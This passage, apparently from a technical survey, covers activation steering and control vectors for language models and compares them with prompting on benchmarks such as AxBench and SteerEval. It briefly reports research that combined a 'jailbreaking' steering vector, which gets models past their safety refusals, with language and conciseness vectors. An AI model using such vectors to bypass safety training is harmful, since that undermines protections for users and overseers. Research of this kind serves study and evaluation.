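| Llama 3.1 70B, written prompt | 4.22 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.36 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| PTG | 2.11 | 1.96 | 2.29 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 1.71 |
| LingGen | 1.17 | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

LingGen has the lowest average and is far steadier than PTG, which does no better than unsteered text when given one target. But PTG is more accurate with all 40 targets.

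LingGen's error of 1.08 is less impressive in absolute terms. Two texts drawn independently from the same source have an expected squared difference of 2, which is what the unsteered model scored. A hypothetical text with the average value of every attribute would score about 1, so LingGen does no better than ignoring the targets and always aiming for the average.

Yet LingGen does follow some of its targets. It missed the requested word count by an average of 1.76 words, compared with 8.44 for PTG and 14.08 without steering. A likely explanation is that a few attributes have rare but very large errors. Because the measure squares each error, one miss of five standard deviations counts as much as 25 misses of one standard deviation.

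Human raters gave LingGen the highest fluency score, 4.60 out of 5, ahead of 4.20 for PTG and 3.73 for BOLT, which adjusts the logits. The study was small, with 40 texts per method and two raters from the researchers' institution, whose agreement was only fair (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance). LingGen's samples also show signs of the training corpus. When asked for four sentences with particular word and phrase counts, it met the sentence count with text that reads like a blog footer, including "This entry was posted on Friday". When asked for two sentences with three dependent clauses, it wrote two sentences without any dependent clauses.

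Elgaar and Amiri also trained the language model with LoRA, so the experiment does not show that an encoder could do this with a fixed model. The same method had higher errors with Pythia-410M (2.04) and GPT-2 (2.47) than OPT-350M had without steering.

LingGen uses a program to measure each attribute in its 6.8 million training texts, so adding a forty-first attribute would mean writing another program and training again. An attribute that only people can judge would need human labels, although Qian and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen may be enough for a coarse attribute. All these methods also require access to the model's internals. Someone with only commercial API access cannot insert trained keys and values, whereas DExperts could steer GPT-3 using its output probabilities.

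### What a prefix can make a fixed model do

Theoretical work suggests that learned prefixes have limits. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) studies trained vectors added to the input of a transformer with fixed weights. It proves that, under some assumptions about those weights, a one-layer model cannot learn both examples in certain pairs whose inputs share a token, however many vectors are added.

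The averaging formula for attention helps explain why. Suppose two drafts both end in "tomorrow", at the same position in the model's input. In a one-layer model, that word produces the same query in both drafts, so the output from the prefix is the same. The prefix can pull the two results toward one common point, by different amounts, but it cannot push them in opposite directions.

Controlling exact length seems to require that. If two drafts have the same number of tokens but one has 50 words and the other has 49, a prefix for "exactly 50 words" must make the model stop after the 50-word draft and continue after the other. A deeper model can do this if its earlier layers have already recorded the word count in the activations, because the two queries will then differ. The theorem therefore suggests that prefixes rely on distinctions the fixed model already makes, but it does not show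 that they cannot control length in real models.

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor that has learned many tasks from its training data. A prompt is then evidence about which task the model faces. They derive conditions under which the best possible prompt makes the model optimal for a task, and conclude that for some tasks only changing the weights can achieve this.

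For example, a predictor trained on coins of every possible bias gives heads a probability of 31/102, or about 0.304, after a prompt of 30 heads and 70 tails. A longer prompt with the same proportion of heads would bring this as close to 0.3 as needed. But no sequence of flips can make it predict as if the bias were either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, because the evidence from any sequence favours biases around a single peak.

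By analogy, a prompt could produce a precise level of formality, such as 0.3, if the training data contained enough writers at that level and the model had learned to tell them apart. It would fail if the target required a mixture or a skill that the model had never learned. This limit applies most directly to written prompts. A learned prefix is not a possible piece of text, so it can put the model into states that no evidence would produce, and the Bayesian argument alone does not determine how much more it can do than a written prompt.

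## Adding a control vector to the model's activations

Training a prefix takes repeated gradient updates. A control vector can come from plain averages instead, because a model's activations already differ when it reads formal and informal text. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in the attribute and in as little else as possible, such as a formal and an informal version of the same email.
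2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for the formal texts and subtract the average for the informal ones.
4. As the model writes, multiply this difference by a steering strength and add it to the activations at that layer for every new token.

Researchers call this vector a difference in means. With h for an activation and α for the steering strength:

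v = average formal activation − average informal activation

h′ = h + α × v

This example uses activations of two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. Suppose two formal texts give activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two informal texts give (1, 2) and (1, 4). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 3), and subtracting the second from the first gives the control vector, (3, −1). If the activation after "Do you" is (2, 2) and the strength is 0.5, the program adds (1.5, −0.5) and gets (3.5, 1.5).

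The effect of steering on the next token is easy to calculate at the last layer. Each token has its own output weights, and its logit is the sum of each weight times the matching number in the activation, ignoring a rescaling step that most models include. If the weights are (1, 0) for "prefer" and (0.5, 1) for "want", the logits are 2 and 3 before steering. Afterwards they are 3.5 and 3.25, so "prefer" moves slightly ahead.

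A vector added at the last layer would change these logits by the same amount whatever the text so far, much like a fixed list of favoured words. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers combine it with the context, so the same vector can favour different words in different sentences.

As with fine-tuning and prefixes, the vector also includes any other consistent difference between the two groups, such as their subject matter. Matched pairs reduce this problem, and averaging over many pairs cancels accidental differences. Turner and colleagues used a single pair, "Love" and "Hate", but later studies typically use dozens or hundreds of examples.

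### Principal components and trained vectors

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It needs no informal texts, but the formal texts may vary mainly in something other than formality. In the example, the two formal activations differ by (2, 2), so the principal component points along (1, 1). Adding (1, 1) would raise the logit for "want" by 1.5 and the logit for "prefer" by only 1. The analysis also does not determine whether to add or subtract the direction.

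Gradient descent can also find a vector. The simplest version keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the vector until the steered model gives formal replies a high probability. RePS (reference-free preference steering), the method in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains on comparisons between a formal reply and a neutral reply to the same prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains that the training objective has two parts. The formal reply should be more probable than the neutral one when the vector promotes formality, and less probable when it suppresses formality.

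Leaving out some weighting, the loss for promoting formality is:

loss = −log σ(average log-probability per token of the formal reply − average log-probability per token of the neutral reply)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the steered model gives the formal reply's tokens a typical probability of 0.3 and the neutral reply's tokens 0.2, σ is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. If those probabilities changed to 0.4 and 0.1, σ would rise to 0.8 and the loss would fall to 0.22. As with contrastive prefixes, raising both typical probabilities by the same factor doesn't change the loss.

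On four sizes of Google's Gemma models, RePS steered better than vectors trained only to imitate the desired replies and better than BiPO, an earlier preference-based method. It greatly narrowed the gap with prompting, which still worked better. RePS vectors that suppressed a concept also withstood prompts designed to defeat suppression, while written instructions to suppress the concept did not.

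### Persona vectors

Writing matched pairs by hand is tedious, especially for a trait like sycophancy. The persona-vector method automates this work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models with human preferences, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

From that description, a language model writes contrasting instructions. For formality, one might be "Write as you would to a judge" and the other "Write as you would to an old friend". The model being steered then answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two groups of answers. Because the questions are the same, most of their subject matter cancels out.

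This recipe relies on the model displaying the trait when asked. If an instruction doesn't change the model's behavior, the two groups of answers will be much the same and their difference will be mostly noise. Even when prompting works, the vector is useful because an operator can choose how strongly to apply it. A negative strength suppresses the trait, which can help when fine-tuning has inadvertently made a model more sycophantic.

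The same vector can also monitor a model without changing its output. Multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in the vector and adding the results gives a score called the dot product. With the vector (3, −1), the average formal activation scores 10, the average informal one 0, and the activation after "Do you" 4.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

No formula gives the best layer or strength, so researchers try several combinations on validation prompts. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried four layers and five strengths for each attribute on Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (14B and 32B).

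The best layer depended on the attribute. Vectors that changed the language of the reply worked best at the earliest layer tested, while vectors for shorter replies generally worked best at the next layer tested (layers 6 and 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). At the latest layer tested, language steering scored close to zero at every strength.

A strength that works in one model may not work in another. Kang and colleagues scaled all their vectors to the same length, but used strengths of 1 to 8 for the Llama models and 10 to 80 for the Qwen models, because the two families' activations differ in size. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues multiplied each strength by the largest activation they had observed for the concept, which makes settings easier to compare.

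For every vector method in AxBench, raising the strength lowered the score for following instructions. The score for expressing the concept rose more or less steadily with strength at later layers, but at earlier layers it rose and then fell.

The two-number example suggests why. Suppose two contexts give activations of (2, 2) and (0, 5), which point 45 degrees apart. Adding the vector (3, −1) at a strength of 10 turns them into (32, −8) and (30, −5), which are less than 5 degrees apart. Most current models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, so direction matters much more than size. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same input in both contexts and can no longer respond properly to the prompt.

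Smaller shifts can also do harm. *LinEAS* (2025) argues that even a simple shift can move activations outside the range the model produced during training, which may weaken both the control and the text quality. It therefore trains simple adjustments at several layers together, with a loss that compares whole distributions of activations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the vector and its strength together, and applies the vector only to the prompt's tokens.

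### Control vectors against prompts and fine-tuning

AxBench, from January 2025, is the best-known comparison of these methods with ordinary prompting. Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. One of the concepts was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary replies from the Gemma model. The model's replies to 10 everyday instructions were then steered at 14 strengths. The prompting baseline instead put a prompt written by a language model before the instruction, with a separate prompt for each concept.

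The concepts came from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations into recognisable parts. An autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a long list of feature values, most of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, has one vector per feature. It rebuilds the activation by multiplying each vector by the feature's value and adding the results to a constant. Training minimises:

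loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × number of active features

The penalty λ makes the autoencoder reconstruct each activation from only a few features. Ideally each feature then stands for one concept, and its decoder vector can serve as a control vector. Training needs no labelled examples, so a single autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate vectors. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, usually by having a language model read texts that activate it.

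Wu and colleagues tested most methods both for detecting a concept in text and for steering. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, instruction following and fluency. In this table, each steering score is an average over two layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering, Gemma-2-2B | Steering, Gemma-2-9B |
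|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Principal component | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Vector trained only to imitate replies | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

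Prompting had the highest average score, followed by fine-tuning. The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one, but steering with a difference in means worked no better on the larger model. Full fine-tuning scored 0.68 on Gemma-2-2B, though only on the first 20 concepts because it is resource-intensive.

An average of 0.24 means that at least three-quarters of the replies got a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency, even at the strength that scored best on the other instructions. The judge could give only 0, 1 or 2 for each property, so any reply without a zero gets a combined score of at least 1.

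A linear probe, which is a classifier trained to tell the two groups of activations apart, detected concepts as well as a difference in means did but scored less than half as high at steering. Training a classifier finds a direction that separates the groups, which may not be the direction in which activations shift when the model expresses the concept. ReFT-r1, the best of the vector methods, trains one vector to both detect and steer. During training, it adds the vector to the activations in proportion to the strongest detection scores in the text.

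One disadvantage for sparse autoencoders in AxBench was that the automatic labels for their features often describe particular words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain part of the poor result. When they chose features by how well the features detected the concept in the training examples, detection rose to 0.92, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

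### Choosing autoencoder features with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. They scored replies the same way as AxBench but chose and labelled features differently, using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. People who post there tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".

For each feature, the researchers measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each match by precision (how many of the posts predicted to have the tag did have it) and recall (how many of the tagged posts were predicted to have it), with a correction for rare tags. They then dropped features with little estimated influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best matches.

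With this selection, features in Gemma-2-9B steered almost as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer and seven of the forums, and held out a second layer to check that the method also worked there.

The comparison with LoRA probably favors the autoencoder, because its 50 matches are all concepts for which it has a good feature, while LoRA's reference score comes from AxBench's own list, with no such filter. The result is good evidence that some features steer well, but weaker evidence that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whichever attribute a user needs.

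Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each feature and describe AxBench as having used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept, so separate strengths seem unlikely to explain the improvement. Better labels and better choice of features are more plausible explanations. Both reduce the autoencoder's original advantage, though, because anyone with labelled posts about baseball could also compute a difference in means directly.

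### Adding several vectors

An operator who wants a short, formal email can add one vector for each attribute. How much the vectors interfere depends partly on the angle between them. Suppose the formality vector is (3, −1). A brevity vector of (1, 3) is at right angles to it, so adding it does not change the activation's dot product with the formality vector. Adding a brevity vector of (2, 1) would raise that dot product by 5, which would make the email more formal as well as shorter.

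Earlier attempts to combine vectors had mixed results, and adding several at one layer often failed. Kang and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. They combined vectors for the language of the reply, its conciseness, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. For comparison, they added written instructions to the same prompts.

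The vectors for language and jailbreaking combined well, and on average they beat written instructions on all four models. For language and conciseness, written instructions generally did better, and the vectors' results varied more from one language to another. When all three attributes were combined, the vectors again did better than written instructions.

Refusals probably explain much of this pattern. Safety training makes models refuse harmful requests even when the prompt tells them not to, so written instructions are at a disadvantage whenever jailbreaking is one of the targets. Language and conciseness are a fairer test of everyday use, and written instructions worked better for those targets. Steered text could also be poorly written. One of the paper's examples of success, a short German answer about vaccines, uses the wrong form of "no" twice ("Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit").

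Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. The language and jailbreak vectors were nearly at right angles, while the language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly at later layers. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles, and three pairs of attributes are too few to establish a rule. The overlap was also greater for languages that need more tokens to express the same content, so it may partly reflect the length of the text. Two vectors that work well separately can also fail when added together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two such vectors whose sum steered a model toward an unrelated task.

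*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a larger set of ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions (for example, one for extraversion and one for introversion). An operator can combine them to create a personality.

### Letting the strength depend on the activations

A fixed vector pushes just as hard on a sentence that is already formal as on one that is full of slang. One alternative is to hold a sparse autoencoder feature at a set value, as Jørgensen and Hansen did. Their procedure amounts to:

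new activation = activation + (set value − current value) × decoder vector

If the target value is 100, the program adds 100 times the decoder vector where the feature is inactive and 20 times where its value is already 80. The program adds less as the feature's value approaches the target, but the target is a value inside the model, not a measured property of the text.

A more elaborate example came from an experiment that was not meant to involve steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, better at mathematics without using gradients. Qwen often got stuck repeating the same lines. Astra changed 0.016 percent of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

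For the edit in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. It then subtracted the average activation for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones, which gave a difference-in-means vector for looping.

Astra did not add a fixed multiple of this direction. It edited the small network (MLP) in two of the layers. Each unit in such a network has its own output vector, which the network multiplies by the unit's current activity and adds to the residual stream. Astra picked the 64 units in each layer that pushed hardest toward looping, and reversed and enlarged that part of their output vectors. At each token, the edit therefore adds:

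(v · a) × looping direction

Here a is the list of the units' activities, v holds one number for each unit, and the dot product v · a sets the strength. Suppose one unit's output vector has a component of 0.2 in the looping direction. Astra's setting of 6 subtracts 1.2 from it, leaving −1.0. If the unit's activity is 3 inside a loop and 0.1 elsewhere, the edit pushes away from looping by 3.6 inside the loop and by only 0.12 elsewhere.

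During Astra's search, the unedited model solved about 9 percent of the practice problems. Removing the looping component from every unit in the two layers raised this to 33 percent, and the final choice of 64 units per layer raised it to 55 percent. The direction mattered, since the same kind of edit with a random direction reached 12.5 percent.

In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that the edit is a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the current activations. They improved the edit further by training a "sensing vector" to set the strength while keeping the direction fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own transcripts did.

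Barry's results show the same pattern, though the difference was smaller. He replaced Astra's search, which had taken about eight hours, with a program that looks for the smallest edit that strongly affects looping tokens and barely affects productive ones. When the program used Astra's direction, the edited model solved 51.7 percent of the 500 test problems. With Astra's own edit, which changed eight times as many weights, the model solved 50.9 percent in the same test. When Barry's program used a direction from Qwen's transcripts, the model solved 47.8 percent.

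The edit helped because looping had been hiding an ability Qwen already had. Astra could not meaningfully improve the math performance of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

Varying the strength may not be essential even for Qwen. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, used gradients to find small weight edits that stop the looping. The edits were concentrated on the parts of the first three layers' activations that hardly vary from token to token. An edit limited to those parts acts almost like a constant vector, and adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy.

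When answers could run to about 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit solved 52.1 percent of the problems and Syed's full-strength edits solved about 45.6 percent. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit solved 6.7 percent and Syed's solved 39.5 percent. Astra's edit combined with one of Syed's at half strength solved 62.2 percent at the longer limit and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone.

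## What happens as the target becomes more specific

Most of the control vectors described so far push toward broad targets, such as formality or brevity, which a model can express in many ways. Control usually gets worse when only a few wordings meet the target. How much worse depends on the method and on whether the target specifies a phrase, a count or a degree.

Two years before Turner and colleagues published their control vectors, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *STYLEPTB* that tests of rewriting covered only broad changes, such as making a sentence formal or positive. Their benchmark has 21 narrow ones, including changing a sentence to the future tense, making it passive and emphasising one adjective. In a sample of 50 pairs from a formality dataset, they could reproduce 72 percent of the rewrites by combining these narrow changes with corrections to spelling and capital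 letters. A formal rewrite can use almost any mix of such changes, but a request for the passive voice allows only one.

Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each type of sentence edit and scored the outputs by how many words they shared with a correct answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-2 scored 0.895 at changing sentences to the future tense, close to people's 0.954. At emphasising an adjective, it scored 0.263, while people scored 0.834. That task involved, for example, turning "The comparable year-earlier number was 56 million a spokesman said" into "A spokesman said the year-earlier number of 56 million was comparable".

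Besides precision, the two tasks differ in the size of the edit and the number of examples available. Emphasising an adjective changes almost nine words on average, against three for the future tense, and the benchmark had only 696 examples of it, against 7,272. GPT-2 also tended to make the requested change but make the sentence unclear and lose some of its content. When asked to emphasise a verb, it scored 4.05 out of 5 from raters for the change, 2.20 for keeping the content and 1.60 for clarity. GPT-2 is long obsolete, and these models were trained to rewrite text, not steered while writing it. Still, narrow changes were hard in this study even for a model with training examples of each one.

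### One aim at three levels

SteerEval, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in March 2026, tests steering in three domains (language features, sentiment and personality) at three levels of specificity. Each domain has eight targets at each level. The first level specifies what to express, the second how to express it, and the third an exact marker that the text must contain.

In the earlier redundancy example, a reply that makes a point and immediately restates it using "in other words" would meet the first two targets but not the third, which requires "(i.e.,".

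A language model wrote the targets, questions and example answers, and people checked them. Each target has 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. Xu and colleagues also had the questions rewritten to invite something other than the target, so that steering has to work against the question. If the target is pride, for instance, a question about how someone succeeded becomes one about which mentors helped, which invites gratitude. Each training question has one answer that meets the target and one that does the opposite, worded as similarly as possible.

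The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, averaged over the three domains. Each score, out of 4, is the harmonic mean of ratings for the target, instruction following and fluency.

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Written prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Principal component | 1.78 | 1.49 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
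| RePS (trained vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For broad targets, the two better vector methods match a written prompt. This is a much better result for vector methods than in AxBench, where prompting easily outperformed them, and it is consistent with other recent work on style. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) reports that single directions control a wide range of chat styles in more than a dozen models.

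When the target is an exact marker, steering with the difference in means works no better than not steering the model, while RePS partly succeeds. Prompting works as well at the third level of specificity as at the first.

The decline is abrupt and comes at the third level. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in means scored 2.68 at the first level, 2.83 at the second and 0.16 at the third. On Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 2.69, 2.70 and 0.14. RePS also fell further on these models, to about 1.0 for exact markers, while prompts scored 2.72 on Llama and 3.11 on Qwen. Vectors seem to work nearly as well when the target specifies how to express something, as long as it leaves the choice of words open.

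The steered replies scored 0.09 because they lacked the marker, not because steering wrecked the text. In separate ratings, they followed instructions and read about as well as unsteered replies. The search for the best strength explains this result. For the difference in means on Gemma, it settled on the lowest available strength for 18 of the 24 exact markers, presumably because nothing higher helped. Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering often damaged the reply without producing the marker. RePS produced markers, but its average fluency at the third level was 3.03, compared with 3.70 for prompting.

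Breadth doesn't guarantee success either. Xu and colleagues built a fourth domain for patterns of reasoning, with targets such as drawing conclusions deductively from stated premises. Even at the broadest level, the difference in means scored 2.04 on Gemma and RePS 2.69, compared with 3.08 for a prompt. (The averages by level that Xu and colleagues quote in their discussion are lower than those in the table, apparently because they include this domain.)

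### How far to trust the third level

GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies on a scale that suits broad targets better than exact ones. A reply scores 4 if the target is its dominant theme and 2 if the target appears only as a minor detail. A reply that correctly uses "(i.e.," once meets the request in full, but the marker could hardly be its dominant theme, so the scores for prompting at the third level may understate how often it worked. A text search would probably not change the result much for the difference-in-means method, because its near-zero scores mean that the judge found no trace of the marker in nearly all the replies.

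Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge can score replies too high or too low when the target is precise. They compared its ratings with human ratings of 432 replies and found a rank correlation of 0.96 at the third level and 0.81 at the first. Whether a phrase is present is easier to agree on than whether a reply sounds autonomous. But if the human raters used the same scale as the model, high agreement doesn't show that the scale measures the right thing.

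Xu and colleagues also don't claim to have found the best settings for every target, especially at the second and third levels. They steered at a single layer in each model and chose each strength using only five questions. Building the vector differently might also help. SteerEval's vectors come from answers with and without the marker, whereas *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) computes vectors from prompts that tell the model to include a particular word.

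The third level tests rarity as well as exactness. The instructions for generating its targets specified features that would seldom appear unprompted, including rare words, odd punctuation and exact counts. "Contains the word *because*" is as exact as "contains the word *hooray*", but many ordinary replies would meet it without steering. SteerEval can't separate the two properties, because almost all its exact targets are also rare.

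In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence from exact targets that are less extreme. They divided 150 targets equally into three groups: surface features (such as using emojis, bold text or capital letters), ways of conducting a conversation (such as asking a clarifying question), and personas, topics and overall styles. They steered three small models on 50 everyday prompts at many strengths, producing 1.4 million replies, and had GPT-5-nano label each one. A reply counted as a success if it met the target and still answered the prompt coherently. They excluded cases where the unsteered model had already met the target.

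Steering Gemma-2-2B with a difference in means succeeded in 12.2 percent of replies for surface features, 29.7 percent for conversational behaviour and 27.0 percent for personas and topics. The pattern was the same on Qwen3-1.7B (10.3, 24.1 and 23.1 percent) and Llama 3.2 3B (9.2, 20.6 and 19.5 percent). These rates are low partly because they appear to average over every steering strength, including many that were far too weak or too strong.

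Surface features were about half as steerable as the others, a much smaller drop than in SteerEval. The drop is probably smaller because "contains emojis" lets the model choose any emoji and put it anywhere, while "contains *hooray*" requires a specific word. The middle group was also slightly easier to steer than the most abstract one, so control doesn't simply improve as a target becomes more abstract. In both studies, vectors controlled surface features less well than other targets, across five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, plus a larger model related to Gemma-2-2B.

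### Exact counts

Ashok and Póczos found an equally sharp contrast between broad attributes and structure in 2024. When they asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to continue a text with world news, raters scored its continuations 7.89 out of 10 for topic and Ashok's own 7.84. The zeros reported earlier for exact noun and verb counts recurred in all five prompt collections and with all three methods tested. A faulty checking program may explain these zeros, so the word and sentence counts are better evidence.

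They compared a plain written request with NeuroLogic, which extends each candidate token into a likely continuation and checks whether the result would meet the target. The figures below are success rates averaged over the five collections.

| Target | Written prompt | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 75% | 20% |
| 5 to 10 words | 69% | 18% |
| 1 to 5 words | 60% | 12% |
| Exactly 5 words | 20% | 9% |
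| Exactly 10 words | 11% | 14% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 95% | 45% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 89% | 94% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 85% | 95% |

Prompts succeeded far less often as the permitted range of word counts shrank to a single number. But Mistral usually managed "exactly two sentences", which is just as exact as "exactly five words". Two sentences can contain almost anything, so the request rules out far fewer texts. Writing two sentences is also close to what the model does anyway. Choosing the best of several ordinary drafts gave two sentences 53 percent of the time and five words less than 1 percent of the time. As in SteerEval, the hard targets were the ones the model seldom hit by itself.

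The wording of the requests may have made the results worse. The published template uses the form "between" a lower and an upper number of words, so a request for exactly five words was apparently written as "between 5 and 5" words. A person would understand this, but the phrasing is odd.

These failures of prompting are the oldest evidence here. They come from Mistral 7B, a 2023 model that far more capable ones have replaced. In SteerEval, three models from 2024 followed written requests for exact markers about as well as requests for broad qualities. The two results don't conflict, because a marker is easier to produce than a word count, which requires keeping a tally. Still, there is now better evidence that untrained vectors do poorly on exact targets than that prompts do.

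### Asking for a degree

A target can also be hard because it fixes an amount, such as anger at level 4 out of 9. To study this, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, first had to build a scale. For anger, happiness, formality and ease of understanding, they had GPT-4 compare replies two at a time and pick the one with more of the attribute. They then turned the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players:

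P(A is angrier than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A reply rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of comparisons. On the anger scale, "Let's work on this issue together" is rated around 860, at the calm end, and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is rated around 2,130, at the angry end. Zhou and colleagues measured the fifth attribute, conciseness, by counting words.

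They divided each scale into ten evenly spaced levels, from 0 to 9:

target rating at level c = lowest rating + (c / 9) × (highest rating − lowest rating)

If formality ran from 800 to 1,700, for example, level 3 would be 1,100. Zhou and colleagues then measured the error between each target and the average rating of the replies written for it. They also counted the spread among those replies as error, since a method can get the average right while individual replies vary widely.

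With written prompts, GPT-4's average error, apparently measured in levels, was between 0.45 and 0.79 for the five attributes. The standard deviation was larger, just over 1 for most attributes and 3.41 for conciseness. Requests for level 5 would therefore produce about level 5 on average, but a single output could easily be a 4 or a 6.

Zhou and colleagues also used representation engineering to test control vectors at different strengths on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Prompts had the lower average error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, which covered five attributes on each model. The vectors' one clear advantage was a lower standard deviation on conciseness, between 0.76 and 0.92, compared with 2.68 to 3.62 for prompts on the same models.

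Both methods relied on calibration. For each model and attribute, Zhou and colleagues tried 20 phrases or strengths on separate questions and kept the ten that best covered the scale. The chosen phrases were not ones a person would guess; the one that got level 3 formality from GPT-4 was "highly inappropriate". With one fixed list of adverbs, such as "somewhat" and "very", GPT-4's average error for formality rose from 0.73 to 1.75. Phrases chosen for other models also worked less well.

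All of these models are now several generations old, and model size had mixed effects on control. From the 7 billion to the 70 billion parameter version of Llama 2, control of conciseness improved but control of anger got worse.

A newer experiment brings calibration to activation steering. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, trained a small network that reads a description of a trait and shifts the activations of a fixed model toward it. Unlike an ordinary control vector, the shift depends on the current activations. The network works in three steps, each starting from the result of the last:

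new activation = activation + (T / 3) × shift computed from the activation, the step and the description

T sets the steering strength. The network learned from replies that showed each trait, without any information about how much of it a user might request. Jin and colleagues added that afterwards:

1. They steered the model at several strengths on ten questions and had GPT-4.1-mini score the replies from 0 to 100.
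2. They fitted a curve to the average scores, forcing it never to fall as the strength rose.
3. For each requested score, they read the required strength off the curve and tested it on ten new questions.

Suppose strengths of 1 and 1.5 give average scores of 40 and 70. A request for 55 is halfway between the two scores, so it gets a strength of 1.25.

With Qwen3-8B, target sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits, the average error was 6.1 points on Llama 3.1 8B, 6.2 on Qwen3-8B and 4.7 on Gemma 3 4B. Each trait needs its own curve relating strength to score. In an updated version for Qwen, reaching a score of 60 took twice as much strength for evil as for hallucination.

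The small errors exclude requests that the method could not attempt. Jin and colleagues made 28 requests of each model, and the fitted curves extended far enough for 22 on Llama, 20 on Qwen and only 14 on Gemma. Gemma's lower error therefore covers half of its targets. The errors are also calculated from averages over 100 replies. If half the replies scored 20 and half scored 100, the average would exactly match a request for 60, although no single reply came near it. This may not matter to a researcher comparing groups of replies, but it does to someone who wants one email at a particular level of formality.

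Even a well-calibrated slider is unsuitable for requirements that must be met exactly. A reply that is slightly too formal may be fine, but 53 words don't satisfy a request for exactly 50. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) uses sliders only for attributes that come in degrees, and strengthens or weakens each one by scaling its effect on the next-token probabilities. It handles word count and the choice of language separately, as strict requirements.

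### Traits, roles and real people

When a target requires specific knowledge, how broadly it is worded no longer predicts well how hard it is to steer toward. Bas and Novak's results for personality traits and public figures are easier to understand when compared with two other groups from the 50 behaviours they tested on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Behaviour | Control vector | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|
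| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
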